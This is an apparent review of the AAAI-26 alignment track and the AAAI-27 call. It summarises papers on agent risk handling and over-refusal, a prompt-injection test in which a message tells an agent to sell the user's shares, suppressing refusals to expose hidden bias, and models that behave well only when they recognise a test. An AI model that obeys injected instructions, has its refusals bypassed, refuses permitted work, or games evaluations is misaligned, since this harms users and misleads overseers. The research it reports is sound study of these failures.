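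Ten models acted as agents on 200 everyday tasks, half of them high-risk, with a prompt that told them to list safety concerns before acting. Asking for consent counted as refusal. GPT-4o completed 82% of the low-risk tasks but refused only 31% of the high-risk ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 73% and 64%. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused 67% of the high-risk tasks, but also 73% of the low-risk ones. GPT-5 had the best balance of safety and helpfulness, but no model refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks. In a separate comparison, the prompt to list safety concerns raised GPT-4o's refusals from 6% to 36% with almost no loss of helpfulness.

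The most informative experiment tested whether models that could detect a risk when asked about it also handled it properly as agents. GPT-4o detected the risk in 92% of cases when the researchers showed it the risky content and asked about it, but it handled only 36% properly as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 92% and 66%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no such gap, with 80% and 82%. A model can therefore pass a written safety test and still act harmfully, which is consistent with the probe results from Hahm and colleagues.

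Fifty further tasks tested prompt injection, for example with a text message that told the agent to sell the user's shares. GPT-4o withstood 3 of the 50 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15. More reasoning helped on ordinary high-risk tasks. OpenAI's o1 refused 86% of a subset of these without images, compared with 41% for GPT-4o with the same prompt, but it took about 26 seconds per response instead of 5. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models can easily identify most of the risks when asked about them directly. A high score would therefore not show that an agent could handle subtle risks.

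### What a refusal can hide

Many tests of social bias ask a model to choose between groups of people and count a refusal as a fair answer, but a model that refuses more often does not always have better values. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) wanted to know what a model would choose if it did not refuse. They used an existing technique that changes the model's internal activity so that it answers questions it would normally refuse.

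The 4,800 questions combine 30 descriptions of people, 16 demographic categories and 10 wordings. Each question asks which of ten groups best fits a description, which may be positive ("a promotable employee"), negative ("a healthcare scammer") or neutral ("a person who drinks water"). An unbiased model would choose each group 10% of the time. One measure of bias subtracts the least-chosen group's share from the most-chosen group's. For example, a model that chooses Americans most often, 40% of the time, and never chooses Iraqis scores 0.4.

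The researchers tested ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Llama 2 13B normally answered 18% of the questions. With refusals suppressed, it answered 99%, counting a question as answered if any of 20 attempts succeeded. All ten models distributed their choices more unevenly than chance would explain. Llama 3.1 8B chose Americans as strong job candidates about nine times as often as an even-handed model would, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model disproportionately chose overweight people for negative descriptions. Larger or newer models were not consistently fairer.

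The intervention itself may have created the biases. Himelstein and colleagues checked this on an older bias test, where the scores changed little. But refusals on that test fell only from 73% to 69%, so the intervention had barely altered the model's behaviour there. The internal activity of a model without the intervention is stronger evidence against this possibility, because it already differed between the answers the model would later favour and those it would not.

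It is also unclear how much a forced choice shows about a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Refusing to name the nationality most likely to commit fraud is the right response, and a model that names one when forced to might still judge individual job applicants fairly. The experiments show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of fairness, but they do not test the researchers' suggestion that hidden biases could affect everyday conversations.

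### Missed targets and side effects

A single score can also hide mistakes in an ordinary task such as rewriting a paragraph. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) separately from side effects on other qualities.

Each text is a point in a space with one dimension per quality, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.2 for length, and a user wants to raise the difficulty by 0.4, to 0.7, without making the text longer. If the model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both, the difficulty is 0.1 too low and the length has increased by 0.4.

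- The steering error is the straight-line distance between the target and the result, √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41.
- Miscalibration is the miss along the requested direction divided by the size of the request: 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
- The side-effect score, which they call orthogonality, is the movement at right angles to the request divided by the total movement. The text moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in length, a total distance of 0.5, so the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

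If a request covers several qualities, the requested direction is a diagonal and the same calculation applies.

The main test has 2,048 requests, with 32 goals for each of 64 texts. It uses fixed formulas, such as a word count, to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved, and even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median score of 0.718, which means a rewrite changes the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested direction.

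Part of the cause is that models change separate qualities of a text together. When asked only to make text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its error was higher when asked to make text harder to read and less formal (0.535) than harder to read and more formal (0.404).

More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the best one reduced side effects but took considerably more computation. Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an 8B model on only two qualities, rewarding it for smaller steering errors. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but the side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The side-effect comparison unfairly favours the original model, which copied the source text in 13% of cases and so caused no side effects in them.

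The measure treats every unrequested change as a mistake, although someone who asks for more difficult prose may be happy for it to sound more formal. It also covers only single requests and qualities that a formula can score. Still, because it separates the two errors, developers can see which one a remedy has fixed, which they couldn't tell from an overall rating of the rewrite.

### Learning that the loss does not show

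Developers track a model's training mainly through its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model can learn something useful while its loss barely changes.

The researchers trained language models from scratch on ten tasks with known solutions, including binary addition, multiplication and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of the tasks, the loss of the best models stayed flat or fell slowly as they increased the computing budget, and then dropped sharply. Similar drops occurred within individual training runs.

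Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to detect, inside the models, the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would use. In binary addition, for example, 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry of 1, which the next column needs. For the early positions in a sum, the probes could detect the carry before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call such internal signals "quiet features". As a baseline, they used the same probes on models with random weights.

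A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers also erased features to test whether the model relied on them. In a model that added 16-bit numbers almost perfectly, removing the carry raised the loss from less than one billionth to about 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Erasing another quiet feature, the next digit of the first number, had no effect on 16-bit addition but badly damaged 32-bit addition.

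These models had already mastered addition, so the experiment shows that a finished model depends on the carry. It does not prove that the carry's earlier, quiet version caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features also became harder to detect after the drop, perhaps because the models had found another way to represent the same information.

For safety, the finding implies that a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a model is not learning a new ability. Building a warning system on this would be difficult, because the researchers knew which intermediate results to look for, and nobody yet knows what these would be for an ability such as deception. General-purpose models also learn from far more varied data than sums and graphs.

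### Reporting harm after release

Testing will miss some failures, so governments and companies also need to learn from those that occur in use. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compare reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The paper has no experiment, so its acceptance suggests that reviewers interpreted the evaluation requirement in the call for papers fairly broadly.

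The framework consists of seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies accountable |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Stage | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
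| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Follow-up | Sharing or disclosing information, audit, regulatory action |

For example, a coding agent's tendency to delete files is a hazard, and connecting the agent to a company's live code creates a dangerous situation. It is a near miss if the agent tries to delete the code but a backup saves it, and harm if the code is lost. Near misses are much more common than serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

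A single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because employees will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. American aviation handles this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system. NASA removes identifying details, and regulators generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the rail industry set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, so they may behave more like the railways.

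Mandatory reporting works better for severe harm, if the rules are clear. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts where the key was also taken. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Wei and Heim therefore favour a combination of systems. Companies might have to report severe incidents quickly and add details later, while voluntary channels without penalties would collect near misses. Users and outside experts also need ways to report, because no single party sees everything. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe how at least ten other sources supplement the main system for reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Agencies should also agree on common standards, which American cybersecurity lacks. It has at least 45 reporting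 requirements spread over 22 federal agencies.

Wei and Heim chose industries for their comparison that had robust reporting systems, which makes reporting look more promising than a random selection might. They did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, and they left out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system. They also offered no settled definition of a reportable AI incident, which any mandate would need. They found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI.

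A later paper, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), includes a template for incident reports, with fields for the AI system's version, its degree of autonomy, the tools it could use and the people affected. According to another, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), raw incident counts cannot show whether AI systems have become more harmful or more people are using them, so analysts should estimate exposure and harm separately.

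## The track's size, its place at the conference and its revision for 2027

The alignment track grew by 61%, from 66 papers in the contents pages of the Philadelphia volume (AAAI, 2025) to 106 in those of the Singapore volume (AAAI, 2026). Over the same year, total submissions to the conference almost doubled, from 15,532 to 30,948, according to the opening slides (AAAI, 2026).

The track's growth looks slow by that comparison, but the conference also became more selective. The main track accepted about 17.5% of papers, compared with 23.4% for AAAI-25. AAAI did not specify which submissions the 17.5% is a share of. It received nearly 29,000 main-track submissions, of which roughly 23,000 remained after policy checks, according to the preface to the proceedings (AAAI, 2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, an account of the main track's trial of AI-written reviews, gives the exact number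 remaining as 22,977 (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026). If the main track accepted 17.5% of those 22,977, it took about 4,000 papers, a third more than the 3,032 of the year before. If it accepted 17.5% of all 29,000, it took about 5,000, and the alignment track grew only about as fast as the main track.

The page numbers support the smaller figure. The alignment volume begins on page 27,188 of the 2025 proceedings and on page 37,204 of the 2026 proceedings. The main track fills the pages before it, so it grew by about 37%. The alignment volume grew faster, from 586 pages to about 980, or 67%, though from a very small base. For every 100 main-track papers there were about 2.2 alignment papers in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026.

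### How hard it was to get in

The slides and the preface do not include a count of alignment submissions, and neither does *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026). In it, the program chairs thank the special-track chairs for handling submissions in "nascent areas that rival (and now dwarf)" the main track of just over a decade ago, but they do not separate alignment from social impact.

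AAAI's schedule of talks lists each paper's number, and the highest is AIA752. If the numbers run consecutively from 1 and reviewers assessed a paper for every number, the track accepted 106 of 752 papers, or 14%, which would be a lower acceptance rate than the main track's.

Both assumptions could be wrong. The numbering may continue past 752, since the list covers only talks, and AAAI published a separate schedule for posters. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *k* numbers are a random sample from the range 1 to *N*, and the largest of them is *m*, a good estimate of *N* is

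m + m/k − 1.

With 50 talks and a highest submission number of 752, the estimate is 766 submissions, which barely changes the acceptance rate. The talks are not a random sample of submissions, but the sample would have to be very unusual for the true total to be much higher.

The assumption that reviewers assessed every numbered paper matters more. A registered paper can miss full review if its authors withdraw it or break a rule, and about a fifth of main-track submissions dropped out this way. If the alignment track lost the same share, its reviewers assessed about 600 papers and accepted about 18% of them, almost exactly the main-track rate. These figures are therefore not good evidence that the alignment track was stricter or more lenient than the main track.

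### What the papers are about

The table sorts all 106 papers, by title alone, under the eight topics that AAAI listed in its call. Each paper counts once, under the topic that fits it best. Attacks, defences, the removal of learned information and training against harmful requests count as robustness and security. Tests of a model's behaviour, biases or reliability count as evaluation, unless they concern something with its own heading, such as explanations. Papers that enforce constraints on a system count as control. Titles that fit none of the eight topics are in the last row.

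| Topic | Papers | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security | 31 | Jailbreaks that use a speaker's vocal style |
| Value alignment and reward modelling | 24 | RLHF when stated preferences flip |
| Evaluation | 18 | Deception in games between models |
| Interpretability | 12 | The internal causes of refusal |
| Scalable oversight and control | 9 | Weak models as supervisors of strong ones |
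| Governance | 2 | Detecting attempts to disguise large computing jobs |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| Participation | 0 | |
| No clear fit | 10 | Colour perception in vision-language models |

Another reader would classify some of these papers differently, perhaps a dozen, but the overall picture would be similar. AAAI grouped the talks in much the same way. Of the ten sessions, three were about robustness, attacks and defences, two about learning from preferences, and two about benchmarks and evaluation. There was one session on interpretability, one on foundations that included a mix of work, and one on oversight and governance.

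Superintelligence and participation have no papers partly because of the sorting rule. The paper on weak models supervising strong ones could have gone under superintelligence, since such research is usually meant to prepare for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Several papers on pluralistic alignment collect opinions from the public, but they use those opinions as training data. None has a title about letting affected communities decide what a system should aim for, which is what the organisers meant by participation. Even with looser sorting, both topics would have very few papers.

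The 2025 volume was closer to the old safety track. Three of its titles were on the verification of neural networks. No 2026 title contains the word "verification", though some of the 2026 papers do prove guarantees of robustness. The 2025 volume also included *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a theoretical paper on whether an AI system would let a person switch it off. No 2026 title is as directly about shutdown.

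### Does all of it belong?

Some of the 106 papers seem to have little to do with alignment. One proposes a measure of how realistic a 3D shape looks, and another is about explaining the diagnosis of melanoma, a skin cancer. If papers like these make up much of the track, its growth is weak evidence of interest in making AI systems act as people intend.

The melanoma paper fits the call better than the 3D paper does. The call includes interpretability and mentions explanations for different audiences, and a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis is clearly one such audience. AAAI scheduled the paper for a talk in the interpretability session. The 3D paper has "alignment" in its title, but the word apparently refers to the match between a score and perceived realism. It is one of the ten papers in the last row of the table, three of which use "align" or a related word in some other sense.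 The ten also include benchmarks for Chinese essay writing and medical reasoning.

Those ten papers are 9% of the track, which is tolerable because the call lists its topics as "including but not limited to" the eight. Four of the ten received talks, nearly the same proportion as among the rest, so reviewers and chairs do not seem to have regarded them as marginal.

A stricter critic could also question whether an attack on stock-prediction models, or on watermarks in 3D scenes, is alignment research. These papers fit the robustness heading, but nothing in their titles concerns a system's goals or anyone's values. AAAI defined the track broadly, so the total of 106 papers shows how much work it was willing to publish under the name of alignment. Fewer papers address the narrower problem of a system that competently pursues the wrong objective. The 33 papers under value alignment and oversight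 are a better guide to that number, though even some of those are technical improvements to preference training that would interest any company that runs a chatbot.

### Signs of standing in Singapore

Fifty of the alignment track's 106 papers received talks, in ten one-hour sessions of five talks each. The sessions ran from 22 to 25 January in the same room and did not overlap, so one person could have heard every talk. AAAI put alignment first among the special tracks when it presented the year's notable features at the opening ceremony.

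Alignment also appeared outside the track. AAAI invites experienced members to give surveys and more speculative talks, and AAAI (2026) lists 19 papers from these senior-member presentations. In one, *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Aarti Singh describes how AI has gone, over 50 years, from relying heavily on human feedback to using very little. Singh argues that whether society benefits in the long run now depends on aligning AI with human goals and values, for which human feedback remains limited. In another, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney ask how superintelligent agents would balance care and control in their relations with weaker beings. The conference therefore published a paper on superintelligence, but outside the track that had invited such papers.

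The awards, however, are evidence that alignment had a lower standing than social impact, the other special track, since a prize is one of the simplest ways for a conference to show that it values a subject. AAAI named five outstanding papers, on subjects such as formal logic, causal structure and robot perception, and two more from the social-impact track, but announced none for alignment. The social-impact track is older and larger, filling one issue of the proceedings and most of another, so AAAI may simply not have set up an alignment award yet.

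No plenary talk had "alignment" in its title, though the subject was not absent from the main hall. The abstracts that AAAI published show where it came up:

- Bowen Zhou, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, planned to end a talk on general-purpose systems for science with lessons about "monitoring, alignment, and operational safeguards".
- Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research proposed to argue that fostering the wisdom to guide machines is a greater task than making them smarter.
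- Four former AAAI presidents were to discuss the future of AI, with risks and possible solutions as one topic among several.
- Alan Mackworth and David Poole, who received an award for teaching, listed "What should the preferences of an agent be?" among three basic questions for students of AI.

Mackworth and Poole come closest to the track's subject. They call the choice of values, and the fair acquisition of preferences, "a major non-technical challenge", whereas much of the research published in the track treats it as at least partly technical. The other abstracts treat safety as a concern that accompanies progress in AI. None of them presents alignment as a research programme with its own results, which is how the track's organisers want the field to see it.

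### The call for AAAI-27

AAAI kept the track for its next conference, in Montréal from 16 to 23 February 2027, and rewrote the call. The stated aim is still to put alignment on a level with capabilities research, but the organisers now add that alignment questions arise in widely deployed systems as well as at the frontier.

There are ten topics in place of eight, and the organisers expanded every topic they kept.

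| AAAI-26 topic | AAAI-27 topic | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment and reward modelling | Same | Which properties survive later training |
| Scalable oversight and control | Same | Systems that developers use internally |
| Robustness and security | Same | Prompt injection and tampering with safeguards |
| Interpretability | Same | Use in auditing and monitoring |
| Governance | Same | Technical tools, such as access controls |
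| Superintelligence | Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research | Oversight of systems that do AI research |
| Evaluation | Same | Models that recognise a test |
| Participation | Pluralistic alignment and participation | What to do when values conflict |
| None | Human-AI interaction and alignment | Manipulation, flattery and emotional reliance |
| None | Multi-agent and societal-scale alignment | Cumulative effects on institutions and work |

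The most striking change is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then do the same for their successors, replaces superintelligence. The organisers still ask how to control systems that may surpass human intelligence, and they have dropped the earlier qualification "in some respects". But they now tie the question to an activity that researchers can observe. For example, if a laboratory has a model write the safety tests for the next model, the tests may share any blind spot the first model has, and the second model could pass with the same fault. A researcher can plant such a fault and measure how often people notice it. Designing an experiment on "superintelligence" in general is much harder, which may be one reason the old heading attracted so little work. AAAI has not explained the change.

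The new question about evaluation is just as practical, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a misleadingly good score. This affects much of the work presented in Singapore. For example, Lee and colleagues ran experiments on simulated phones, and their results are informative about real use only if agents behave similarly on a real phone. The added question about training is which alignment properties last when developers train a model further. Hahm and colleagues had already presented a case of this in Singapore, in which chatbots became less cautious after harmless training as agents.

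Some other additions also follow work the track published. Incident reporting, the subject of Wei and Heim's paper, now appears by name under governance. Pluralistic alignment, which several of the 2026 papers covered, now has its own heading.

Authors can choose from 22 keywords, up from 12. The organisers dropped only "superintelligence" and corrected the spelling of "corrigibility". The 11 new keywords include evaluation validity, auditing and assurance, prompt injection, and manipulation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

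The general call for AAAI-27 lists alignment as one of three technical tracks, beside social impact and the main track. It describes the alignment track's scope in a separate paragraph, which is close to the one for AAAI-26 and leaves out recursive self-improvement.

#### A fifth criterion

For 2027, the organisers kept the four review criteria from AAAI-26 and added a fifth, "empirical and infrastructural contribution". Reviewers are to consider whether a paper offers a rigorous measurement, study, dataset, benchmark or tool that others can build on. If a study involves people, they must also consider whether its design is appropriate.

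This should help papers such as *FindTheFlaws*, whose main product is a dataset. It could also improve experiments with human participants, a weak point in some alignment research. But it could hurt theoretical work. Nayebi's lower bounds on communication come with no dataset or tool, and a philosophical paper on the meaning of intelligence, which received a talk in Singapore, contains no measurements. Reviewers can still credit such work for a new method or perspective under the older criteria. However, AAAI has not said how to weigh the five criteria, and a reviewer who treats them as a checklist will mark theoretical papers down.

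#### Dates and chairs

The alignment track had the same deadlines as the main track for AAAI-26, according to a mailing-list announcement from June 2025. For AAAI-27, its deadlines were 24 days after the main track's. Main-track abstracts were due on 21 July 2026 and full papers on 28 July, while alignment-track abstracts were due on 14 August and full papers on 21 August.

Because of the gap between the two deadlines, authors can now submit a paper to the main track in July and move it to the alignment track in August. AAAI still refuses to transfer papers between tracks, but in the new call it tells anyone who has already submitted to the main track to withdraw the paper and submit it again. The gap was too short for authors to resubmit papers that the main track had rejected, because first-phase rejections were not due until 24 September, but it may bring in some papers that missed the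 July deadline. A rise in submissions for 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence of growing interest than a rise under equal deadlines.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is chair for the third time, now with Mitchell Gordon, also of MIT. AAAI listed Hadfield-Menell alone in April 2026 and had added Gordon by July. Lindsay Sanneman and Sarath Sreedharan no longer chair the track, though Sreedharan is organising the demonstrations in Montréal. The track has gone from five chairs to three to two. Hadfield-Menell's return gives it continuity, but with only two chairs, both at MIT, it has a narrower range of outside connections than it had in 2025.

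Balaraman Ravindran, who helped run the Safe, Robust and Responsible AI track in 2024, is one of the two program chairs for the whole of AAAI-27. AAAI was due to notify authors of its decisions on 30 November 2026, and final versions of accepted papers were due on 14 December.
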